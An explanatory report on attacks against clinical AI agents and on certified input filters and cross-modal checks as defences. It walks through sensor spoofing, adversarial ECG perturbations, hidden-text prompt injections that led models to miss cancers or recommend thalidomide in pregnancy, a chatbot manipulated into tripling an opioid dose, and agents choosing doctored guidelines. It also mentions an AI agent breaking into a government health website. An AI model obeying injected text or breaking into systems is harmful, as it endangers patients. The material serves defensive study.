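# Certified input filtering and runtime cross-modal checks for clinical AI agents

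## What does a clinical AI agent read, and how can those inputs be manipulated?

A clinical AI agent is a software system, built on a large language model (LLM), that reads data about a patient and can call tools, for instance to page a clinician or draft a medication order. Someone who can change what the agent reads may be able to change what it does without ever touching the model. Certified input filtering and runtime cross-modal checks are two defences against that kind of manipulation. An input filter is a step before the agent's decision that passes, cleans, flags or blocks an input. It counts as certified if its designers can attach a guarantee to it: either a proof that covers every change in some stated set, or an error rate that holds under stated assumptions. A cross-modal check works while the system is running. It compares two sources of information, such as a heart signal and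 a doctor's note, and tests whether both could be true of the same patient. ("Modality" here means the type of data.)

Older medical AI mostly did one task with one input, such as labeling an X-ray or a heart tracing. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe how developers now combine such models with health records, document retrieval and software tools, so that evaluation has to cover the integrated system as well as the individual model. Security also has to cover the integrated system, because each added source gives an attacker another way in.

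### A patient at home

A hypothetical patient in her seventies is at home after a hospital stay for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. A chest patch records her electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical activity of the heart, and a wristband measures her pulse by light, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). Her agent receives both of these biosignals, which are measurements of the body over time. It also reads her medical record, with clinicians' notes and the messages she sends, and retrieves passages from clinical guidelines when a question of treatment comes up. It can page the nurse on call or propose a drug, which a physician then approves or rejects.

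Each source with its own path to the agent is a channel, so this agent has four: patch, wristband, notes and guidelines.

The patch's electrodes pick up a voltage of around one millivolt. A circuit amplifies it, filters out unwanted frequencies and converts it to numbers, which travel by Bluetooth to her phone and from there to a server. Software on the server cleans the recording, and a neural network, separate from the language model, gives it a rhythm label such as "normal" or "atrial fibrillation". The agent receives that label and a heart rate. The wristband shines a light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies as blood pulses through the vessels. Software splits the trace into single beats and computes the intervals between them. Irregular intervals suggest atrial fibrillation.

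Text takes a shorter route to the model. A clinician, another hospital or the patient writes something, the record stores it, and the agent's software copies it into the prompt, the text that the language model reads. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds guidelines to the same prompt by searching for the passages closest to the question. An attacker can intervene at several points along these routes.

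| Where | Heart signals | Text |
|---|---|---|
| At the source | Radio waves or light act on the sensor, or altered firmware changes the reading | Someone writes a misleading note or message |
| In transit | Someone nearby rewrites values over the wireless link | Malicious code in a browser edits a message before it leaves the computer |
| In preprocessing | Software on the phone or server changes the samples before they reach the classifier | A scanned page or image carries hidden words into the prompt |
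| In the record | A stored recording or its label changes | An entry appears, disappears or changes |
| In a retrieved document | Does not apply | A guideline passage loses a warning or gains a false endorsement |

### Tampering with the sensor and the device

Encryption protects data only after a device has digitised it, so it cannot stop an attack on the sensor. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is fatal within minutes if untreated. They then used an antenna to radiate an artificial heartbeat at the machine's leads. After a minute or two, the false peaks appeared on the printout and the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. The team had made the attack easier by leaving two leads disconnected and placing them within 5 centimetres of the antenna. They could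 also suppress pacing and trigger shocks in implanted heart devices from one to two metres away in open air, but the range fell below 5 centimetres when the devices were in a salt bath that imitates the body.

Light-based sensors can also be fooled. In *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a small device from off-the-shelf parts whose transparency is controlled electronically. Held against a PPG sensor, it absorbs light in the rhythm of a living pulse. In experiments with 36 people and three commercial sensors, it successfully faked atrial fibrillation 96.7% of the time. The attacker needs a few seconds of the victim's real pulse signal to copy and about a minute with the unworn wristband, but does not have to break into any software. These requirements suggest someone close to the patient, and the paper lists relatives, carers and dishonest healthcare staff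 among the possible attackers, along with patients who falsify their own data. For the woman at home, a faked episode could lead the agent to propose treatment she does not need.

The device itself may also be compromised. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), found a backdoor in every firmware version it analysed of the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor that displays vital signs, and warned that an outsider could use it to alter the monitor's configuration. CISA's *Fourth Frontier Frontier X Mobile Application, Frontier X2* (2026) covers a wearable heart monitor, which is much closer to the patch in the example, and describes a flaw that could let an attacker change clinical readings. According to Security Arsenal, a security vendor, the attacker would need to be physically nearby but could use ordinary hardware, and could also alter recordings already stored on the device.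 An attacker could also tamper with data in the software of a phone or watch, but Wang and colleagues point out that this usually requires deep system privileges, which manufacturers have made harder to obtain.

### Adversarial perturbation and prompt injection

A forged pulse replaces the real signal outright. An adversarial perturbation is subtler: a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* adds the condition that the change leaves the meaning of the input intact. Write *x* for a recording (a list of voltages), *f* for the classifier and *δ* for the change. The attacker looks for a *δ* such that

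*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with |*δ*ₜ| ≤ *ε* at every moment *t*.

The bound *ε* keeps the change small enough that a cardiologist would give the same diagnosis before and after. Random noise of that size is rarely harmful. The attacker finds a harmful *δ* by using the classifier's gradients, which show how its error changes when each voltage rises or falls slightly, and adjusting the voltages step by step to increase the error.

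Prompt injection is the counterpart for language models. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests defences for single models and for medical systems made of several cooperating models. It uses "prompt injection" to mean text that an attacker plants in a system's input data to change the system's answer. The text can be a command, but it can also persuade without containing anything that looks like an instruction, for example by citing an expert consensus that does not exist.

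Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text, with no dependable marker between them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* separates direct injection, where the user's own prompt changes the model's behaviour, from indirect injection, where the text arrives some other way. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that, for an agent that reads records, ordinary data tampering such as an attack on a hospital database can now lead to prompt injection, because anything in the database may end up in a prompt. Retrieval adds to the exposure. In the scenario described in *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, the attacker plants text in the medical knowledge base and never contacts the patient or the model.

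### What an attacker can reach, and what an attacker knows

How much harm these manipulations can do depends on the attacker's access. The weakest attacker can only write text. *The Model Knows Better* assumes such an attacker, who adds text to the patient's record, leaves the rest of the input unchanged, and cannot see the messages that cooperating models exchange. In the running example, this could be an outside clinic whose letters enter the record, or anyone with the password to the patient's message account.

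Another attacker can alter one signal, like the relative who has the wristband for a minute while it charges. An attacker who can alter several channels at once is more dangerous. The patch and the wristband may both report through the same phone, even though they seem independent, so someone who controls the phone can alter both signals. This matters for cross-modal checks because they rely on the attacker being unable to falsify two channels consistently.

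Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can reach. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Prompt injection generally works without inside knowledge, but adversarial perturbations are strongest with it. Some attacks combine inside knowledge with physical reach. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a white-box attack that delivers a computed perturbation by radio to a muscle-activity sensor, at 1 to 10% of the natural signal's strength. Earlier work had injected false brainwaves by radio. An adaptive attacker knows the defence as well as the model and designs the manipulation around it, which defeats many defences that appear effective against other attackers.

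### Perturbed heart recordings

The best-known demonstration on heart signals is *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), in which Han, Hu and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public competition, each between 9 and about 60 seconds long. They trained a 13-layer network of a design that had won the competition, and it reached an accuracy of 0.88 on recordings held back for testing.

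Standard attack methods, borrowed from image recognition, left square-edged steps in the tracing that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues therefore smoothed the perturbation by averaging each point with its neighbours while they searched for a change that would make the network misclassify the recording. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the target diagnosis was "normal", which would be the worst error for the patient in the example because the agent would have no reason to page anyone.

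Two specialists, one of them in the electrical disorders of the heart, examined 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average they judged 246.5 pairs to show the same rhythm class and disagreed with the original diagnosis in the other 1.4%. In a second test, they tried to pick out the altered recording from each pair. They succeeded 95% of the time with the older, square-edged attack and 62% with the smooth one, where guessing would give 50%. When the team added random noise to the altered recordings and smoothed the result, they could still produce misclassified recordings for 87.6% of the examples they had successfully attacked, so a little extra sensor noise would probably not have undone the attack.

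These attacks required full knowledge of the network and the ability to edit the digital recording. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers conceded that a hacker would find them hard to repeat with data from a real device.

Han and colleagues computed a fresh perturbation for each recording, but Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, computed a single one that works on many patients' recordings. They let the perturbation be visible, as a slow, smooth wave of at most 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the lead, that looks like disease. Of the successful attacks, 90.2% made the classifier report a heart attack. A clinician glancing at the tracing might well agree with the classifier's diagnosis, though Jia and Liao cite only a general assessment by cardiologists and give no counts like those of Han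 and colleagues.

Their results also show how much an attacker gains from knowing the classifier. The perturbation succeeded 82% of the time against the network used to compute it, 58% against a different type of network trained on the same data, and 31% against a third type. On two other collections of recordings, it succeeded 29% and 35% of the time. An attacker who has to guess which classifier the patch uses therefore succeeds much less often, but still succeeds sometimes. Retraining on perturbed examples, a common remedy, made a classifier withstand 90.2% of these attacks but reduced its accuracy on unaltered recordings. Even the version that Jia and Liao recommend as the best compromise had an accuracy of only 71.2% on those recordings.

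### Hidden words and doctored guidelines

Attacking language models takes less skill, and the success rates are high. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that accept both images and text (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core) on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Each of the 594 attacks added a short instruction to describe the organ as healthy. The instruction appeared either in the accompanying text or inside the image, where it was sometimes so faint or small that a person would easily overlook it.

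All four models missed cancers even without interference, so Clusmann and colleagues measured attack success as the rise above that baseline miss rate. Under attack, the share of missed lesions rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the models, attack success was 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49% for MRI, 58% for CT and 61% for histology (stained tissue under the microscope). Each image type had only three patients, so these differences do not mean much, and only the one between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant. A second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, did not solve the problem. Adding an instruction to behave ethically helped one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

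The attacker in this scenario never accesses the model. Clusmann and colleagues list plausible points of entry, including the disc on which an outside radiology practice sends its images. The home patient's agent would face the same risk if it accepted a photograph of a rash or a scanned referral letter.

The models above date from 2024. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial test of whether newer ones do better. In the main experiment, the researchers altered the patient's message in 108 simulated consultations with three small commercial models. The model recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of them (94.4%), and the unsafe advice persisted two exchanges later in 75 of the 108. In October 2025 they tested the flagship models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by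 simulating malicious browser code that added hidden text to the patient's first message. With the hidden text, the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman in 14 of 15 attempts. Without it, they did so in none of 15. Fifteen attempts at a single scenario are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the models' safeguards could still be bypassed in late 2025.

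An agent also chooses among sources, which exposes it to a risk that a chatbot may not face. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 hospital cases and had 21 models choose, for each case, between an authentic guideline excerpt and a sham copy with one of ten kinds of modification. Some shams omitted a drug warning or an allergy notice, while others contained a wrong dose, a false citation or a line instructing the model to prefer them. Across 10,500 decisions, the models picked the sham 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

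Much of the models' apparent judgement was a preference for whichever option came first, which they picked in 72.7% of decisions. They were right 82.3% of the time when the authentic guideline came first, but only 36.7% of the time when the sham did. An attacker who can push a document to the top of the search results therefore gains a large advantage regardless of its content.

The kind of modification also mattered. Models chose 61.7% of the shams with a missing drug warning, 43.8% of those with an inserted command, and 11.9% of those marked as outdated versions. The counts behind these rates add up to 12,002, more than the 10,500 decisions, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the exact figures. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions can't detect a missing warning. If somebody deletes the sentence about bleeding risk from a guideline on blood thinners, the remaining text is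 still accurate, well-formed medical prose. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the models' written explanations described the two excerpts as equivalent.

The experiment simplifies real practice because each model chose once between two labelled texts, with no live search or chance to check further. An agent that could look up the original guideline might do better.

### Outside the laboratory

Every success rate so far comes from a simulation or a laboratory bench. When Foo Kune and colleagues published their results on sensor attacks in 2013, they stressed that there was no recorded case of a hacker corrupting an implanted heart device, according to Interference Technology. A 2019 survey, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, found public demonstrations of such attacks only in laboratories. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, said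 in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* that it was aware of no incidents, injuries or deaths related to the flaws in those monitors. Security Arsenal reported no confirmed exploitation of the wearable heart monitor.

Text attacks have come closer to clinical practice. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how the British security firm manipulated a public medical chatbot. The chatbot's maker, Doctronic, also supplies the system that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot. Mindgard's researchers fed the chatbot invented regulatory updates, and it produced a clinical note that tripled a patient's dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid. Mindgard says such notes go on to a real doctor. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) quotes a member of the team who called systems like this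 some of the easiest he had ever broken.

Doctronic did not dispute that its chatbot could produce such text. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) reports the company's defence that the text could have no effect. The system in the Utah pilot takes medications from the patient's records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against external databases. It is limited to a fixed list of 190 drugs, which excludes controlled substances. Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not that system, and its founder acknowledged that the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. If Doctronic's description is accurate, these limits would have stopped the tripled dose whatever the model wrote. They would give less protection with an agent like the one in the example, which may propose new drugs. Neither news account reports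 whether a physician ever received the manipulated note and believed it.

No published case appears to document harm to a patient from deliberately manipulated input to a clinical AI agent. In the AI incident at the centre of KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), an OpenAI agent was the attacker, breaking into an Australian government website that held health data. The lack of published cases is only weak reassurance, because a well-made perturbation or a missing guideline sentence is hard to notice and the channels for reporting such events are new. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

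## What does it mean to certify an input filter?

"Certified input filtering" does not appear to have a settled definition, and researchers use similar terms for different arrangements. The filter in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) tries to compute a robustness certificate for each image and forwards only the images for which it succeeds. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), the certificate applies to the filter itself and gives a lower bound on how often it catches harmful prompts after an attacker has added text to them. Security engineers also use the term input sanitization, which *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes as identifying invalid inputs and then blocking them or removing the dangerous parts. Sanitization need not come with a guarantee, and the paper warns that machine-learning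 models do it unreliably.

The earlier definition of a certified input filter, one with a proved or calibrated guarantee, is broad. A usable guarantee must specify the property that holds, the perturbation set (the input changes over which it holds), the confidence, and the part of the pipeline it covers. If any of these is missing, a hospital cannot tell which attacks the certificate rules out.

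### What a certificate has to name

The certified property is whatever the designers wrote down, which may be narrower than what a clinician cares about. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes checking that an output meets a stated specification from checking that it is true of the world, and attempts only the first. In one example, a clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommendation, although the drug label it retrieved contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug. A proof that the tool added up the support correctly would be valid but would not help the patient. The paper also tests machine-checked rules for an agent that works with computer files. The rules blocked 67% of the unsafe actions in the test, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but missed the paper's 95% target because they did not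 describe all the unsafe actions.

The perturbation set needs a measure of distance as well as a size. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers present certificates, prove that a certificate in one measure of distance can fail to cover changes that are smaller in another. For example, a ten-second ECG with 300 readings a second contains 3,000 numbers, and a certificate might cover every change whose overall size (the square root of the summed squares) is below 1 millivolt. An attacker who shifts every reading by the same amount reaches that limit at 1/√3000, or about 0.018 millivolts per reading. The slow waves that Jia and Liao added to ECGs rose to 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, so they would very probably fall outside this certificate.

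How confident we can be in a certificate depends on the method behind it. Exact methods trace every possible effect of a change through the network, but Cullen and colleagues point out that they restrict the network's design and need much more computation as it grows. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority result, works with almost any network, but its certificate has a small probability of being wrong, which is set in advance.

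A certificate for the patch's rhythm classifier covers the label, not what the agent does with it. It may also leave out earlier steps in the pipeline. If the designers state the certificate for the cleaned recording, cleaning could amplify a small change to the raw voltages enough to move the recording outside the certified set.

A good test score does not certify a filter. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched a model's responses for known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the comparison eventually failed. If future attacks were random draws from the same source, zero failures in 15,000 would put the true failure rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But attackers deliberately look for attacks the testers left out, so their attacks are not random draws. The better reason to trust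 this filter is that it compares each response with a finite list. Its designers could prove that it blocks every response containing a listed string. That proof would be a certificate, but it would not cover a secret in some other form. The filters on incoming prompts had no such list, because an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways.

A regulator's approval permits a company to sell a device for a stated use, after a judgement about benefits and risks to patients, while a certificate is a mathematical statement about one component. A product could have either without the other. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "certified" suggests more security than the mathematics guarantees, and that people who trust it may skip other security measures. They note that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard both expect organisations to keep monitoring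 risk, and a single proof cannot replace that monitoring.

### Four guarantees under one name

Most of the literature on certified robustness offers a guarantee of stability: the decision stays the same throughout a set of inputs. For a recording *x* with label *f*(*x*), it states that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *r*,

where *d* measures the size of the change and *r* is the certified radius. If the home patient's recording gets the label "atrial fibrillation" with radius *r*, nobody can turn that label into "normal" with a change smaller than *r*.

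A certified label may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input. All its outputs qualify for a certificate, though none is informative. A recording that somebody has already manipulated can qualify too. This is less damaging if there is a known limit on how much the attacker can change the recording. If the received recording has radius *r* and the attacker changed it by less than *r*, the original would have had the same label. An attack that altered the label must therefore have changed the recording by at least *r*, as the forged pulse on the wristband would.

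A filter that can decline to answer allows a guarantee closer to what a hospital wants: every manipulated input in the set is either handled correctly or flagged. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines this for an input *x* with correct label *y*:

*f*(*x*) = *y*, and *f*(*x*′) is either *y* or a flag for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*.

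Without the condition on the unaltered input, a filter that flagged everything would meet the definition. The definition refers to the correct label, so designers can prove that it holds only for recordings that experts have already diagnosed, and they report the share of those recordings for which it does. A figure of 80% would mean that, for four in five patients like her, a perturbed recording of atrial fibrillation either gets the right label or goes to a nurse, but nobody could say whether she is one of the four. An attacker who can't change her diagnosis could still trigger flags until the nurse stops looking at them.

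*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* gives a guarantee of this type for text, using a method called erase-and-check. The method deletes parts of a prompt, runs a safety classifier on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the attacker added no more than the procedure deletes, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt. The filter therefore catches attacked prompts at least as often as the classifier catches unaltered harmful ones, and measuring that rate doesn't require running any attacks. The method would not help with a guideline that has lost its drug warning, because deletion can't restore missing text.

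A calibrated guarantee bounds how often the filter makes a particular error. Suppose a filter scores how closely an incoming heart recording resembles the patient's earlier ones, to keep other people's recordings out of her record. Its designers could set the threshold so that at most 5% of other people's recordings pass. This guarantee relies on future cases resembling those used to set the threshold, rather than on a perturbation set in the usual sense. It does not limit how many of her own recordings the filter wrongly rejects.

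The remaining guarantee comes from designing the system so that untrusted content cannot reach a given decision, whatever it contains. The agent's software could take drug names and doses only from entries that her physician has signed, and use messages and retrieved guidelines only in a summary for the nurse. No wording in a message could then change a dose. Doctronic says its Utah system renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, which would be a guarantee of this type. Koomullil's design also limits the language model to proposing actions, and a small, separately checked program decides which ones go ahead.

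Two theoretical results explain why designers of text filters might prefer this to judging content. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful prompts can be computationally infeasible for a filter outside the model. For agents that store memories between sessions, *SMSR* (2026) proves that a deterministic filter that judges entries by content alone cannot have a worst-case certificate against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because some hostile entry always passes. The proof assumes that fluent text exists close to any target in the numerical space that retrieval systems use to compare meanings, so it applies most clearly to filters that judge by similarity. Neither result rules out a certificate for a limited set of changes, such as the one erase-and-check provides.

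A guarantee by design depends on provenance, the record of where each input came from. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026), a study of agents that take commands from decoded brain signals, proves that an auditor cannot confirm such a guarantee from a log that omits either the source of the text or the action that followed. Two episodes could leave identical logs even though untrusted text steered the agent in only one. Even with complete logs, a signed entry may be wrong, the nurse may believe a false summary, and a message may affect a decision that the rule does not cover, such as whether to page anyone.

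### Where the 5% comes from

The calibrated guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns almost any score into a bound on an error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives this guarantee from exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores is equally probable. Scores drawn independently from one population meet this condition.

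In this example, the unauthorised calibration cases are 199 heart recordings from people other than the patient, none of which the designers used to build the filter. Each gets a score, *S*₁, …, *S*₁₉₉, with higher scores for a closer resemblance to the patient. A new unauthorised recording has score *S*₂₀₀. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the 200 positions when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest.

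For *n* calibration cases and a target error rate *α*, the threshold *τ* is the *k*-th smallest calibration score, where

*k* = ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉ = ⌈0.95 × 200⌉ = 190

and the brackets mean rounding up. The filter accepts a recording whose score reaches *τ*. To do that, the new score has to be higher than at least 190 of the calibration scores, which puts it in one of the positions from 191 to 200. There are ten of these, so

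P(*S*₂₀₀ ≥ *τ*) = 10/200 = 5%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives a similarly brief proof. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A useless score still keeps false accepts to 5%, but it also rejects about 95% of the patient's own recordings. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, *k* is larger than *n*, and the filter has to reject everything to meet a 5% target.

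Tai's rule accepts any score that reaches the threshold *τ*, but when ties are possible, the inequality that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove covers only scores that exceed it. If a coarse scoring method gave every recording 0.9, the threshold would also be 0.9, so every new recording would reach it and none would exceed it. Accepting only scores strictly above *τ* solves the problem.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 199 recordings that the designers might have collected. For the set they did collect, the true rate is fixed and probably somewhat different. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the share of unauthorised cases that the filter rejects follows a Beta(190, 10) distribution across calibration sets. The false-accept rate is therefore between roughly 2% and 8% for about 95% of sets, and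 above 5% for nearly half of them. The tutorial recommends around 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. It also warns that the errors may fall mainly on one group, so a filter could meet the 5% target while almost always accepting recordings from the patient's sister.

The argument fails at its first step if an attacker shapes the new case, because the new score is no longer equally likely to occupy every position. The attacker can do this without altering a signal. Suppose the true false-accept rate is exactly 5%. An attacker who can compute the score could collect recordings from 50 strangers and submit the one that scores highest. The chance that at least one of the 50 reaches the threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With access to the scoring model's gradients, the attacker can instead adjust a single recording until it passes. Tai proves that, under mild conditions, a large enough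 adjustment defeats any such threshold, and in the paper's tests on brain signals the false-accept rate rose to nearly 100%. Statisticians can correct for a change in the population if they know how it has changed, but an attacker will not tell them.

The bound still holds if the attacker cannot influence the recording that the filter scores. Tai therefore assumes a separate confirmation recording that the attacker cannot reach, so the bound stays at 5% however strong the attack on the other input is.

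### Is flagging easier than classifying?

Tramèr proves that, with unlimited computing time, the largest small perturbation a filter can reliably detect is at most about twice the size of the largest one a classifier can reliably withstand. Many researchers have built detectors on the assumption that flagging a manipulated ECG is easier than diagnosing it correctly, because the filter does not have to work out what the original showed.

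The proof turns a detector into a classifier. Suppose a detector satisfies the correct-or-flagged guarantee for a recording *x* with label *y*, up to distance *ε*, and an attacker moves *x* by at most *ε*/2 to *x̂*. The new classifier runs the detector on *x̂* and returns the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector flags *x̂*, the classifier searches all the recordings within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector does not flag, and returns the label the detector gives that recording.

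The search always finds an unflagged recording, because the original *x* lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector labels it correctly. The recording it finds is within *ε*/2 of *x̂*, which is itself within *ε*/2 of *x*, so the recording is within *ε* of *x*. Within that distance the detector either flags a recording or labels it *y*, and the search excludes flagged ones, so the answer is *y*. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. A similar argument shows that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector robust at *ε*.

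The resulting classifier is impractical, since searching every recording near *x̂* is intractable for a neural network, but the reduction is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors for images and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector misclassified 5% of ordinary images, wrongly flagged up to 20% of them and missed up to 19% of attacks at distance 4. Even if these errors never overlap, at least 56% of images are unaffected by any of them. The reduction then yields a classifier that is right on 56% of images under attacks at distance 2, compared with 10% for the best known classifier.

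Such a classifier could still exist, because it has unlimited computing time and the known ones do not. Tramèr replies that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the reduction needs no extra data. The more likely explanation for the detectors' reported results is that most of their designers tested them only against attackers who did not know about the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the 14. Detectors with proven accuracy fit the reduction closely. One had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a given distance, and the best certified classifier had 39% at half that distance.

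The same check works for ECGs. Suppose a vendor claims that its detector catches nearly all perturbations of up to 0.2 millivolts with few false alarms. If that is true, there is also a classifier, though perhaps a very slow one, that reads nearly all ECGs correctly under perturbations of up to 0.1 millivolts. The retrained classifier that Jia and Liao recommended fell well short of that even on unaltered recordings. The vendor's claim would therefore be remarkable, and a hospital should ask whether the testers took the detector into account when they designed their attacks.

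The reduction holds for any distance metric, including edit distance, but it requires each input to have one correct label, and much of what an agent writes has no single correct version. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies attackers and defenders with limited computing power. In its model, detecting bad inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification. For tasks with many acceptable answers, the paper constructs a case in which a defender can answer correctly but provably cannot detect the attack, given certain cryptographic assumptions.

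Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, explain where a proof for classification breaks down when extended to free text. Their defence for classification flags an input when two models disagree about its label, which works because two correct labels have to match. If one model labels the patient's ECG normal and another labels it atrial fibrillation, at least one is wrong, but if two models draft different advice for the nurse, both drafts may be fine. The proofs that rule out a general theorem about free text use artificial tasks built from encryption, so they don't rule out a useful flag on clinical notes.

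## How can a filter for heart and brain signals be certified?

Designers can calculate the certified radius of a recording from the labels that the classifier gives to many noisy copies, or from how far each layer of the network could move the output.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier *f* into a new one, *g*, which returns the label that *f* gives most often to noisy copies of a recording *x*. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation *σ*, and independent from one reading to the next:

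*g*(*x*) = the label *c* with the highest P(*f*(*x* + *η*) = *c*), where *η* ~ N(0, *σ*²*I*).

Suppose *f* returns "atrial fibrillation" for noisy copies of the patient's recording with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that *g* then returns "atrial fibrillation" for *x* + *δ* whenever

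‖*δ*‖₂ < *R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here ‖*δ*‖₂ is the size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. This version assumes all the remaining votes could go to a single rival label. If they are split among several, a slightly longer formula gives a larger radius.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on *x* and the other on *x* + *δ*. If *δ* is small relative to *σ*, the clouds overlap heavily and the votes cannot differ much. To find the largest possible difference, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst classifier that still gives "atrial fibrillation" a share *p* of the votes at *x*. It turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*, at a distance of *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*. Moving the cloud towards that boundary reduces the share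 of votes to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖₂/*σ*),

which stays above one half as long as ‖*δ*‖₂ is below *R*. Any other classifier with the same votes at *x* does at least as well. With *p* = 0.99, a change as large as *σ* leaves "atrial fibrillation" with at least 91% of the votes, and a change twice as large leaves it with at least 63%.

The theorem holds regardless of how *f* works. It is also tight, because for any change *δ* larger than *R*, some classifier has the same votes at *x* but a different label at *x* + *δ*. No formula can therefore give a larger radius without using more information about the network.

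Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. In the procedure that Cohen and colleagues used, the software picks the likely label from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence bound on *p*. If the bound is above one half, the software returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. Cohen and colleagues set the chance of returning too large a radius to at most 0.1%. At that setting, "atrial fibrillation" needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes for a bound of 0.99. The designers also have to train *f* on noisy recordings, because a network trained only on clean ones may fail on the noisy copies.

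### What the radius covers in an ECG

If the patient's patch takes 500 readings a second from one lead, a ten-second window contains 5,000 numbers. With noise of 0.05 millivolts and a bound of 0.99, the radius is

*R* = 0.05 × 2.326 ≈ 0.116 millivolts.

As in the earlier ECG example, this budget applies to the whole window, so the certificate covers smaller changes to each reading when the attacker changes more readings.

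| Readings shifted by the same amount | Largest shift the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.116 millivolts |
| 50 (a tenth of a second) | 0.016 millivolts |
| 5,000 (the whole window) | 0.0016 millivolts, or 1.6 microvolts |

A shift of 0.1 millivolts that lasts for 50 readings has an overall size of 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71 millivolts, which is six times the radius.

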